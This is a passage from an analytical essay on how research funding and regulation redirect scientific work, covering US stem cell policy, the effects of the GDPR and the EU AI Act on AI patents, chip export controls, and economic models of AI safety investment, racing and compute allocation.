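Researchers at the 25 leading American universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 but then recovered almost completely, while researchers elsewhere in the country recovered only partly. Furman and colleagues estimate that the shortfall over the whole period averaged about 33 percent at the leading universities and 46 percent at other institutions.

The leading universities probably did better than others because they could raise private money. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, and by 2006 donors had given it about $50 million. Its scientists kept separate laboratories for embryonic stem cells. A less famous university would have struggled to find such donors, so the same federal rule restricted its researchers more.

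State money arrived too late to start the recovery, which was already under way before any state awarded research grants. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in November 2004 through Proposition 71, but the first state grants came from New Jersey in December 2005.

State money may have mattered more later. Vakili and colleagues compared five states that began funding the research in 2005 or 2006, including California, with states that never did. Publications followed similar trends in both groups until about 2007, then rose in the states that funded the research and fell in the others. States provided $250 million for embryonic stem cell research in 2007, while NIH spent $88 million on it in 2008. States that were already strong in the field were more likely to fund it, which could explain part of the difference. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of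 California's Proposition 71 from that of other states' programmes. California eventually produced 30 percent of American papers on embryonic stem cells.

### Foreign partners and foreign rivals

American scientists could also work with researchers in countries that allowed research on new stem cell lines. Furman and colleagues found that papers with only American authors fell behind the most. Papers with both American and foreign authors fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards.

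Vakili and colleagues add that from 2002 to 2010, Americans working on these cells had co-authors in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as in constrained ones. In other stem cell research and RNA interference, the ratio was only 1.5. They suggest that Americans may have collaborated abroad to hedge against restrictions at home. But scientists in permissive countries wrote about 4.9 times as many papers on these cells as those in constrained countries, so Americans who chose partners at random would also have worked mostly with people there. The 3.9 ratio is therefore weak evidence that Americans sought out looser rules.

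In 2004 more than 200 members of the House of Representatives told President Bush that researchers had already moved to countries such as Britain. The publication studies don't track individuals, so they can't show how many moved. Research can also shift between countries without anyone emigrating, when scientists abroad see an opportunity. Vakili and colleagues quote a doctoral thesis by Dominique McMahon, who interviewed people in China, India and Brazil. Several told her that American reluctance made regenerative medicine, which includes stem cell research, a strategic field to enter.

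If foreign scientists take up the work that Americans drop, a national restriction prevents less of it worldwide than domestic figures suggest. Someone who objects to destroying embryos anywhere would then overestimate what the policy achieved by looking only at the shortfall in American research.

### Whether scientists turned to substitutes

Some American scientists may have changed topics within the field. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, sorted papers into those on deriving new cell lines, those on how the cells turn into specialised tissue, and those on medical uses.

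| Period | US share of work on deriving lines | US share of work on specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | 25% | 25% |
| 2002–2005 | 14% | 32% |
| 2006–2008 | 27% | 33% |

One would expect this pattern if the policy mainly discouraged people from deriving new stem cell lines. However, the figures for deriving lines are based on only two American papers in the first period and five in the second. In the third period there were 30, and 20 of them had foreign co-authors.

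Congress had already barred federal money for deriving embryonic stem cell lines, so Bush's policy probably discouraged derivation mainly by reducing demand for new lines. Scientists who relied on federal grants could no longer use new lines, which made creating them less worthwhile. A ban on adopting a technology discourages research on it in the same way.

Adult stem cells were the obvious alternative to embryonic ones, and the government favoured them. Furman and colleagues report that it spent about $550 million on stem cell research in 2005, of which only $24 million went to human embryonic stem cells. They decided against using research on adult and animal stem cells as their main comparison group, because scientists could easily switch to it from embryonic stem cell research.

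The results suggest that few American researchers moved to other stem cell research. If many had, the American share of that research would have risen, and the shortfall in American embryonic stem cell research would have looked larger by comparison. Instead, the estimated shortfall for 2002 and 2003 is 36 percent when compared with other stem cell research, 59 percent when compared with RNA interference, and 46 percent when compared with unrelated papers from the same journals. America therefore seems to have been losing ground in other stem cell research too. Many laboratories used several kinds of stem cell, so the policy may have harmed this other research instead of sending people to it. Other countries may also have been expanding stem cell research of every kind.

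A closer substitute appeared in 2006. Shinya Yamanaka's group at Kyoto University added four genes to mouse skin cells and made some of them behave like embryonic stem cells. In November 2007, his group and one at the University of Wisconsin did the same with human skin cells. These cells, called induced pluripotent stem cells, can be made without an embryo.

American policy probably didn't cause this discovery. Yamanaka worked in Japan, and Bush didn't order the government to support such alternatives until June 2007, after the mouse experiments. Scientists also had reasons to want these cells regardless of what the US government funded. Many people objected to destroying embryos, and tissue grown from a patient's own skin might avoid immune rejection. The restriction may have led more American scientists to work with the new cells once they existed, but the publication studies don't test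 this.

The discovery also depended on embryo research. Yamanaka's group used earlier studies of mouse embryos to choose its genes, and scientists then needed human embryonic stem cells to check how closely the new cells resembled them. In Gans's model, progress on one approach does not help the other, so the substitute can only benefit when researchers move to it. But in this case, a rule that drove all researchers out of embryonic stem cell research might have delayed the substitute.

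Barack Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009, and by January 2013 NIH had approved 200 stem cell lines. In January 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research*, NIH stopped funding research that uses fetal tissue from abortions. It also said it would seek comment on ways to reduce or replace reliance on human embryonic stem cells.

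### How AI differs

Many American stem cell scientists kept working on stem cells and found a new funder or a foreign partner. If AI researchers responded the same way, fewer of them would move to Scientist AI after a restriction on agents than models with a fixed pool of researchers predict.

The stem cell policy also had a different purpose from a rule meant to prevent harm from AI agents. Bush objected to using taxpayers' money to encourage the destruction of embryos, so scientists who found private money weren't defeating his stated aim. A regulator trying to prevent harm from agents would consider the rule a failure if researchers kept developing them with private money, because the harm comes from using agents, regardless of who paid to develop them.

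Withdrawing public money from AI research would also affect different people than it did in stem cell research. Most of the stem cell scientists worked at universities, many of which depended on federal grants. The leading AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so a cut would hardly affect them. It would affect LawZero, which governments are helping to fund. A general cut in public funding for AI research could therefore slow work on LawZero's alternative to agents more than work on agents.

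A ban on using AI agents would take away the revenue companies earn from selling them, and donors could not easily replace it. Harvard's stem cell institute could do a great deal with $50 million, but the same amount would pay for very little at a leading AI company. The ban could therefore move more AI researchers than the stem cell policy moved biologists.

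## What regulation has done to AI research so far

No major government has banned an entire approach to building AI, so the evidence comes from milder rules. The most studied is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and limits what organisations may do with personal data. It raises the cost of AI methods that learn from people's data, though it isn't specific to AI.

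Such a rule might reduce AI research, push it into other countries, or shift it to different methods. The third effect matters most to anyone deciding whether to regulate agents, because nearly all of the ban's benefit in the worked example came from researchers taking up another approach. Most studies instead count a country's patents, which mainly shows whether research has declined.

### Whether Europe produces less AI research

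*Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) examines 559,962 AI patents from 48 countries, filed at the US patent office between 2000 and 2019. It compares EU members with countries that have weaker privacy laws, and leaves out six countries, including Japan and Israel, whose laws are about as strict as the EU's. After adjusting for research spending, population, earlier AI patents and other differences, it estimates that EU countries produced 10.8 percent fewer AI patents a year than the earlier gap between the two groups would predict.

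Northeastern University's *AI innovation drops under EU data regulations, researcher says* attributes the drop to the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. But in their main estimate, Yoon and colleagues count every year from 2011, when the EU's data protection supervisor revived plans for a reform, as after the GDPR. Seven of the nine years they count therefore came before the law applied. They argue that inventors prepare for expected rules, and they report that the effect also appears if the period starts in 2016 or 2018.

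2011 is an awkward starting point, even though inventors may well anticipate a law. Deep learning, the method behind most of today's AI, took off in 2012, and American and Chinese companies invested heavily in it. Anything else that helped AI in those countries more than in Europe would look like damage from the GDPR. Yoon and colleagues report similar results when they exclude the countries with the most people or patents, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. Their main model also doesn't fully account for lasting differences between countries, although a supplementary test does. And because they use American patents, they miss Europeans who file only in Europe.

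Their estimates for different national cultures are another reason for caution. In EU countries that score low on "indulgence", a measure of how freely people pursue enjoyment, they report about 103 percent fewer AI patents, which is impossible. They got this figure by reading changes in the logarithm of patents as percentages. The correct figure is about 64 percent, and the same correction changes the headline figure only from 10.8 to 10.2 percent. In countries where people readily question authority, the estimated effect of the GDPR is positive. The culture scores may reflect other differences between countries.

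In the London School of Economics discussion paper *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) conclude that EU regulation has not suppressed innovation. They use applications to the European Patent Office, but their test of the GDPR covers computer security and cryptography, not AI. Between 2015–17 and 2019–22, patents in those two fields grew by 23 percent in the EU and 47 percent in the United States. Patents they classify as high quality grew faster in the EU, by 71 percent compared with 44 percent in the United States.

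A patent counts as high quality if its applicants come from more than one country or its inventors come from at least three countries. This standard measures international collaboration as much as quality. EU research programmes often require partners from several countries, so European patents could meet the standard more often without becoming more valuable.

Tomić and Dragičević also compared the EU with a "synthetic EU", a weighted average of the United States and Japan that had followed a similar path in privacy technology before 2018. Afterwards, the EU's share was 4.6 percentage points lower than the synthetic EU's. They then repeated the comparison for 11 other countries, as if each had passed the law. The EU's result ranked third of the 12, so it could easily be due to chance.

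None of this contradicts the estimate for AI patents. A privacy law gives companies a reason to buy security technology, so inventors could do more security work and less AI research. Tomić and Dragičević also stress that EU patenting did not fall in absolute terms after any of the regulations they studied. That is a weak test in a fast-growing field, because research can grow every year and still grow more slowly than it would have without the regulation. Over roughly the same years, total research spending rose from 1.98 to 2.19 percent of GDP in the EU and from 2.78 to 3.41 percent in the United States.

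They attribute Europe's lower research spending mostly to its fragmented capital markets, its mix of industries and its lower public research funding. They calculate that regulation explains about 2 percent of the difference. However, they measure regulation with a general index of product market regulation, which reveals little about privacy or AI rules. Their calculation is therefore evidence that regulation is not the main reason for Europe's lower research spending, but it is weaker evidence that the GDPR had no effect on AI.

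### The AI Act's short record

The evidence on the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024, is weaker still. Tomić and Dragičević find that the EU had 98 percent more core AI patents in 2021 than its 2016–20 average, compared with 79 percent more in the United States and 102 percent more in the rest of the world. But their data end in 2021, the year of the proposal, and most patents filed that year would have come from research that began earlier. They suggest that industrial policy, including the EU Chips Act, helped, but the Chips Act dates from 2023 and can't explain a rise in 2021.

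In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) studied AI for healthcare, comparing approvals of AI medical devices, patent filings and venture capital before and after the Act was announced. Their data covered six years and came from sources that included American regulators and the World Intellectual Property Organization. They found no sustained, statistically significant change, except that average values in one dataset, from the OECD, differed between EU and non-EU countries.

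This is some evidence against the claim that the announcement alone would drive medical AI out of Europe. But developers did not yet have to comply with the Act's main requirements for medical devices. Device approvals also reflect research from years earlier, so they would change late even if researchers had changed direction at once. Of the three measures, patent filings are the closest to research, but they show how much research was done, not which methods it used.

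### How a change of direction can look like a decline

In *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues studied government support for AI, such as research grants, fellowships and public computing infrastructure, in 42 countries. They followed individual inventors before and after their country adopted a national AI policy, and compared them with inventors in countries that had not adopted one. Following the same people controls for lasting differences in ability and keeps China's rise as an AI power from dominating the results.

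One study of AI patents measured each patent's novelty by comparing its text with that of other AI patents from the same period. Novel patents took longer to develop and were riskier. They were more likely to become breakthroughs, but also more likely to receive no citations.

After a country adopted an AI policy, its inventors produced more novel patents, both in number and as a share of their work. Their total output and average citations fell relative to those of inventors elsewhere, then began to recover after about three years, especially for breakthrough patents. Output still rose in the countries with policies, but more slowly than in the others. The policies therefore seem to have changed what inventors worked on and slowed the growth of their output in the short term.

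The study can't fully separate the effects of the policies from those of other events in the same countries at the same time. Liu and colleagues argue that governments cited AI's promise, not a slump in research, as their reason for acting, and that the results hold without the United States and China. Novelty and output both fell in many European countries. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because European policies relied more on rules and ethical guidance, which may have left inventors less freedom, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

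A rule can lower patent counts by leading inventors to change methods. Suppose 100 inventors each file one AI patent a year, and a new rule leads 20 of them to take up an unfamiliar method, where they file half as many at first. The total falls to 90, although nobody has stopped working. Yoon and colleagues attribute a drop of about this size to the GDPR. Mathematicians who changed fields after the Soviet Union collapsed had a similar gap in their output.

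### Whether research moved elsewhere

If research moves from a regulated country to an unregulated one, a comparison between the two exaggerates the loss. Suppose each produces 100 patents, and the research behind ten of them moves from the regulated country to the other. The regulated country now produces 90 and the other 110, so the regulated country appears to be 18 percent behind. But it has lost only 10 percent of its patents, and the world has lost none. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their national totals don't show how companies spread research across countries.

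Companies outside Europe must also comply with the GDPR if they handle the data of people in Europe. If an American company cuts back its research because of the GDPR, the research gap between Europe and the United States shrinks, and comparing the two makes the law appear less harmful than it is.

Tomić and Dragičević provide the most direct evidence on movement. For each AI patent, they compared where the inventors lived with where the applicant, usually a company, was based. When a patent had inventors or applicants in several countries, they split it among those countries, so the totals include fractions.

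| Year | US inventors, EU applicant | EU inventors, US applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 80.9 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| 2020 | 101.2 | 72.2 | 29.0 |
| 2022 | 98.3 | 76.6 | 21.7 |

In every year, EU applicants used more American inventions than US applicants used EU inventions, which Tomić and Dragičević describe as a net flow of AI talent from the United States to the EU. But the records show only who owned an invention, not whether anyone moved. A French engineer who emigrates to California and joins an American company counts as an American inventor, so the table would omit the kind of move that worries European governments.

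Patents with European inventors and American owners more than doubled between 2018 and 2022, while those with American inventors and European owners rose by about a fifth. European research may have been coming under American ownership, or American AI companies may simply have been growing faster. The data begin in 2018, the year the GDPR took effect, so they can't show whether the law changed anything.

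### Evidence that researchers changed methods

The best evidence of a change in direction comes from *Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024). Frey and his colleagues classified AI technologies by how much data they need, then examined patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021. They compared applicants with more and less exposure to EU markets, not just countries, to account for the GDPR's effect on companies based outside the EU.

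During the 2010s, AI research as a whole moved towards data-intensive methods. After the GDPR, patent applicants with more exposure to the EU moved the other way, filing more patents on data-saving methods and fewer on data-intensive ones than before. Companies based in the EU accounted for most of this change, which the GDPR seems to have caused. Frey and colleagues also find that the law appears to have reduced total AI patenting in the EU.

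The change was small. A blog post, *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?*, quotes the researchers as finding that EU-based applicants increased data-saving patents by 1.6 percentage points and reduced data-intensive ones by 1.5 points. These figures deserve some caution, because the post describes the worldwide trend as a move towards data-saving methods, which contradicts the paper's abstract. In the worked example, the share of researchers on A had to fall by about 36 points before an adoption ban was better than doing nothing. The GDPR is far milder than a ban, and companies can often comply without changing their methods, so a ban on agents would probably move more people. But the GDPR result doesn't support the assumption that researchers move freely between approaches whenever costs change.

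*The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, a student thesis by Rydfors, compared AI patents from Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with those from Canada and Israel between 2011 and 2021. It found no statistically significant effect of the GDPR on either the number of patents or the share in data-saving fields. A comparison of only five countries could easily miss an effect as small as the one Frey and colleagues report. Israel is also a poor comparison. Yoon and colleagues excluded it because its privacy rules are as strict as the GDPR.

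In the full count, the patents on security and cryptography grew more slowly in the EU than elsewhere, which suggests that the GDPR did not draw many European inventors into privacy technology. American companies that sell in Europe need privacy technology too, so some of the demand the law created may have led to research in the United States.

*Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) reviews research which found that some firms moved from radically new products to smaller improvements in existing ones after the GDPR took effect. Together with the findings of Liu and colleagues, this suggests that public funding may lead to more novel work and compliance costs to less. That would be a problem for a regulator who hopes that restrictions on agents will move researchers to Scientist AI, which is much more than a small improvement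 to an existing product. However, the two sets of results come from different firms and use different measures, so they aren't directly comparable.

Compliance costs also affect who does the research. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite a 61-country study that found companies heavily exposed to the EU lost an average of 8 percent of their profits after the GDPR took effect. Small technology firms lost more, while large IT service providers showed no significant decline. Frey and colleagues find that the law strengthened established companies in AI. If those companies favour the leading approach, a rule that costs everyone the same amount could help that approach keep its lead.

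### Chip controls and efficient training

A government can also redirect research by restricting something researchers need. Since October 2022, the United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had adapted for China by slowing the connections between them. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that kept the chips calculating while data travelled over those connections. This software would have been less useful to a company whose chips had faster connections, so the export controls probably encouraged DeepSeek to write it.

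DeepSeek's experience is a single case without a comparison group. Cheaper training is valuable everywhere, and American companies work on it too. Measuring the effect of the controls would require evidence that Chinese researchers turned to efficiency more than similar researchers elsewhere. DeepSeek also used its savings to build another large language model, as its American competitors were doing. A shortage of chips may therefore change how researchers pursue an approach without leading them to abandon it.

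### What current laws encourage researchers to do

The AI Act is more like a rule on adoption than a ban on research. It exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, and it exempts product research and testing until a company puts the product on the market or into service. In principle, a company can therefore work on any approach in its laboratory and face the Act's requirements only when it releases something.

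Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that the exemption fails when academics share their work in the usual way. Researchers often publish a model or its code alongside a paper, and major AI conferences encourage this. Under the Act, even a free model can count as made available on the market if it is supplied in the course of a "commercial activity", a term whose meaning is unclear. A researcher who posts a model online might therefore have to meet the same requirements as a large company. For a high-risk system, these include managing risks and keeping documentation for as long as the system exists, with fines of up to €15 million for violations.

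The European Commission has described the Act as not applying to research before a system reaches the market, and a court might interpret the exemption broadly. The Act also has separate exceptions for open-source AI. Wernick and Meding make a legal argument and do not measure whether anyone has stopped publishing. But if researchers accept the argument, they have a reason to publish the paper and withhold the model, or to avoid projects with companies that might undermine the exemption. That could especially slow an approach that is already behind, because free tools attract newcomers, as they did with the Kinect.

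Many of these duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its requirements for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028. A researcher starting a three-year project now still has reason to consider these requirements, unless she expects another delay.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish plans for managing severe risks and to report serious safety incidents. These duties give companies a reason to hire people who can assess and control risks, but the duties are the same whether or not the model is an agent.

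A developer who expects a state law to be struck down or repealed has less reason to redirect research because of it. In autumn 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considers onerous.

Uncertainty about how a rule will apply may be especially harmful to a new approach. According to a study that Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite, companies introducing the first medical device of its kind spend about a third longer in the US approval process than those that follow. Clear guidance from regulators shortens the delay. AI developers don't generally need approval before release, but the first company to sell a Scientist AI might have similar trouble showing how rules written with today's systems in mind apply to its product.

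### Laws based on size and use

Neither the AI Act nor the RAISE Act sets different duties for agents than for systems like Scientist AI. The AI Act prohibits some uses, such as social scoring, and treats others as high-risk, including hiring, border control and medical devices. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and presumes that they pose systemic risk if their training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its definition of a general-purpose model mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data, but developers could use it for either approach.

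These rules give researchers reasons to build smaller models or to avoid certain uses. A Scientist AI that matched today's largest agents in size and generality would face much the same duties, even if it were safer. Size limits might help it a little at first, because early versions of a lagging approach are likely to be small, but that advantage would disappear as it caught up.

The GDPR doesn't name AI approaches, yet it seems to have moved some inventors towards data-saving methods by making data more expensive. Similarly, a rule could affect agents and Scientist AI differently without naming them if it applied to something only one of them does. For example, a law could require safeguards in proportion to how much a system may do without human approval. Developers of agents would bear most of the costs, and developers of systems that only estimate probabilities would bear little. The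 regulator wouldn't have to decide in advance which approach is safer.

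## Shifts between capability and safety work inside AI companies

A company that builds agents can respond to regulation by continuing to build them but changing how much of its staff, data and computing power goes into making them safer. Gans's model leaves this choice out. Several newer models focus on it, and their results differ on whether a safety rule leads to more safety work or less.

### How a weak safety minimum can backfire

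Many AI products pass through two companies. A general developer trains a model, and a specialist adapts it to a particular use, such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them. The moves come in this order:

1. The regulator announces the minimums.
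2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and chooses how safe to make it.
4. The specialist adapts the model and can make it safer still.
5. Customers pay for the product, and the companies share the revenue.

Either company can withdraw, in which case neither earns anything.

In the simplest version, customers pay only for safety. Suppose each unit of safety brings in 1 of revenue, the companies split revenue equally, and adding safety costs each company the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 however safe the model already is, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer adds 0.25 for the same reason. The product's total safety is 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875 after costs.

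If the specialist must deliver a safety level of at least 0.49 and the developer faces no minimum, the developer can stop working on safety altogether, because the specialist has to make up the shortfall. Making it up costs the specialist 0.240 and brings in 0.245, so it stays in business. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product is slightly less safe than before the rule.

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, by as much as a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue by stopping than it would save, so it carries on as before.

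In their own calculation for a minimum of 0.49, Laufer and colleagues also let the companies renegotiate the split to maximize joint profit. The developer then takes 88 percent of the revenue, and the specialist makes no profit. Safety is again 0.49, of which the developer supplies 0.245. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, some weak minimum on the specialist backfires whenever both companies get part of the revenue.

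The problem is smaller if the specialist keeps most of the revenue. When the developer gets a fifth, for example, only minimums between 0.45 and 0.50 backfire. The problem is larger if safety work is expensive for the specialist. If it costs the specialist four times as much, unregulated safety is 0.31, and a minimum of 0.20 lowers it to 0.20. This could matter for agents, since a company that only adapts a model may have little ability to correct faults from its original training.

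The table returns to equal costs and an equal split.

| Minimum | Safety the developer supplies | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 on the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1.00 on the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 on the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 on the developer, 1.00 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

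A strict safety minimum for the specialist alone doubles safety but takes all of the specialist's profit, so any further cost would drive it out of the market. Minimums for both companies achieve the same level of safety and leave both better off than without regulation. Each company collects half the revenue from the other's safety work, so both would gain from a deal to do more, but without a rule neither can trust the other to keep it.

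The EU's AI Act sets duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses, so it covers both kinds of company. Whether it avoids the problem depends on how demanding each set of duties is. Nobody can use the model to determine this, because its units of safety don't correspond to anything a regulator measures.

### When specialists make up the difference anyway

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no such backfire. In its model, one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or is fined. The provider invests in safety first, then negotiates an access fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

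Each firm has a target level of safety and does whatever work the provider leaves undone to reach it. Suppose the target is equivalent to 100 units of training data and the provider's work is worth 60, so each firm adds 40. A legal minimum of 90 changes nothing because the firms already reach 100. A minimum of 120 makes each firm add 60, and the provider does as much as before. Tsoy shows that a legal minimum for the firms never reduces the provider's investment.

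Tsoy attributes the different result to the earlier model's simple cost formula and lack of competition between specialists. The two sets of formulas suggest a more specific reason. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount whatever the developer does, so a developer who does less has a less safe product and earns less revenue. A minimum removes that loss by forcing the specialist to make up the shortfall. Tsoy's firms make up the shortfall even without a rule, so a weak minimum gives the provider no new opportunity to do less. The provider still invests because its work saves the firms money, which lets it charge a higher fee.

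The right model probably depends on the type of fault. A travel agency can collect examples of bad booking advice and train its chatbot to avoid them. It could do much less about an agent that deceives its users only in rare circumstances. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become less frequent with more training data.

A minimum safety requirement for the developer is the safer choice for a regulator who doesn't know which model applies. In both models, it raises safety or leaves it unchanged, unless it is strict enough to drive the developer out. Tsoy warns that strict rules reduce profits, which could drive developers out or slow adoption. In his model, fines for accidents also increase safety investment but have the same drawback. Subsidies avoid this drawback, but the government has to pay for them.

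In Tsoy's model, firms try to outdo each other on safety, so they usually invest more in it than would maximise the industry's joint profit. But competition also reduces the profit they can gain from safer products, which can lower total investment. The provider may invest too little because it has to share the gains from its work with the firms.

### Races to be first

Competition looks worse when companies race to finish first. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model a race to build artificial general intelligence, systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks, in which each company divides its resources between speed and safety. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, each company in the model puts a larger share into speed as more companies enter, so the technology arrives sooner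 and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

A company may keep racing even when it expects the technology to do more harm than good. It would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. If one company can convincingly commit to slowing down, its rivals have less reason to hurry and should slow down too. This might explain why some AI companies ask for regulation. A rule that binds everyone can leave the regulated companies better off, as in the model of Laufer and colleagues.

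According to UChicago Harris, restricting resources such as computing power doesn't always improve safety. If there are only a few competitors, giving them more resources can improve it, because they can then do safety work and still make progress. The three economists therefore see a case for limiting the number of companies and supporting those that remain. They also see merit in a public project that puts safety first, which could encourage private companies to be more cautious.

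There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in AI races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. If companies behave similarly, a rule that sets back only one of them could lead that company to develop AI less safely. However, people playing a simplified game don't have to consider lawsuits, customers or staff, as a real company does.

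Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much a common rule might slow AI companies. The paper's "takeoff period" starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies would complete this period in 18 months. It would take 69 months if a rule set the same research effort for all three, at the level that maximised their joint payoff.

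The 18 months is an input to the model, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of competition so that companies choose to go that fast. Only the 69 months is a result, and it depends on the scenario's assumptions about danger. The finding that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule is probably more reliable, because it follows from rivals slowing down only partly in response.

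### Computing power as the scarce input

Models of researcher allocation that assume a fixed pool include only people, but AI systems now do some of the research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic rated its own work using its own models, and other companies might define leading a project differently.

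If AI systems did most of the research, computing power would be the scarce input. A company can switch chips from training agents to testing a different design within a day, while people may need years to retrain. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also warns in the filing that some of its infrastructure could turn out to be poorly suited to its needs if they change, so computing power can be hard to reassign too.

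The pool of computing power is also growing fast. According to figures Gan takes from the filing, Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing and infrastructure quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion, doubling about every six months. If an industry with 12 percent of its computing power on a lagging approach doubled its total in six months and gave all the new capacity to that approach, the approach's share would rise to 56 percent without anyone stopping existing work. If the number of researchers stayed constant, new entrants would take years to produce the same shift. This comparison assumes that the research needs only computing power, which isn't yet true.

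Automated research would also complicate a ban on agents. If agents do much of a company's research, a ban that covers internal use removes part of the workforce that was supposed to move to Scientist AI. A ban that exempts internal use keeps that workforce but lets companies continue running systems the regulator considers dangerous. In Gans's model, a ban on using an approach never reduces the ability to do research.

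### Where extra computing power for safety should come from

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan considers a single company during the takeoff period. The company initially uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. A regulator wants more safety research and must decide whether to take the computing power from customers or from capability research.

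The regulator chooses the split between capability and safety work that gives the lowest probability of catastrophe, within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. Each new level of capability can arrive at most 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the company.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger at every later stage. If s is the percentage of computing power that goes to safety, knowledge grows at

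½ + ½√(s/5)

times its original speed. Half of what the company learns needs no dedicated computing power, for example because it comes from studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so tripling the safety share from 5 to about 15 percent speeds up learning by only 36 percent.

If a company takes computing power for safety work from customers, capability research stays on schedule. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each dangerous stage. But the company also spends longer at each stage, and customers wait longer for better models. The delay is modest because computing power keeps growing. Halving capability research's share of computing power extends the takeoff from 18 months to about 22.

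| Policy | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up a constant share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Customers give up more at the start | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Research gives up a constant share | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |

The last row shows the case where customers can never use more than 45 percent of the computing power. Early safety work does better than a constant share because the knowledge protects against everything that follows. Customers also lose less early on, when there is less computing power and models are weaker.

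These probabilities are scenario judgements rather than estimates. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan sets the productivity of safety research to match a judgement that the probability could fall to 40 percent, which he treats as the effect of a 12-month pause. He therefore assumes from the start that safety research works well. The best policy of this kind that he tests, which adjusts the shares more often than those in the table, lowers the probability from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if it starts at 25.

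He also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the danger continues, a constant policy with the same limit on lost services leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent.

Whether the regulator should take computing power from customers or slow research depends largely on what happens to the computing power that capability research no longer needs at the end of the takeoff period. It doesn't depend on the initial probability. If customers can use that computing power, they lose a lot if the takeoff period ends late, so the regulator should take computing power from them instead of slowing research. In the main scenario, this holds if customers end up with more than 63.5 percent of the total.

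Where the resources for extra safety work should come from also depends on the share of its computing budget that a company already spends on research. Above about 64 percent, Gan finds that extra safety work should come out of capability research, regardless of what customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at most 27 percent of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to paying customers. The remainder, at least 73 percent, would put Anthropic above the threshold if it were all research, but it also includes free users and the company's internal use. Gan cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about half of its computing budget on research and development in 2025, which would put OpenAI below the threshold.

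In Gan's race model, which uses the same scenario, more safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than slowing down does. Making all three companies spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, while the common rule on research lowers it to 4 percent. But that rule extends the takeoff period by more than four years, much longer than the 12 months that the single company could delay.

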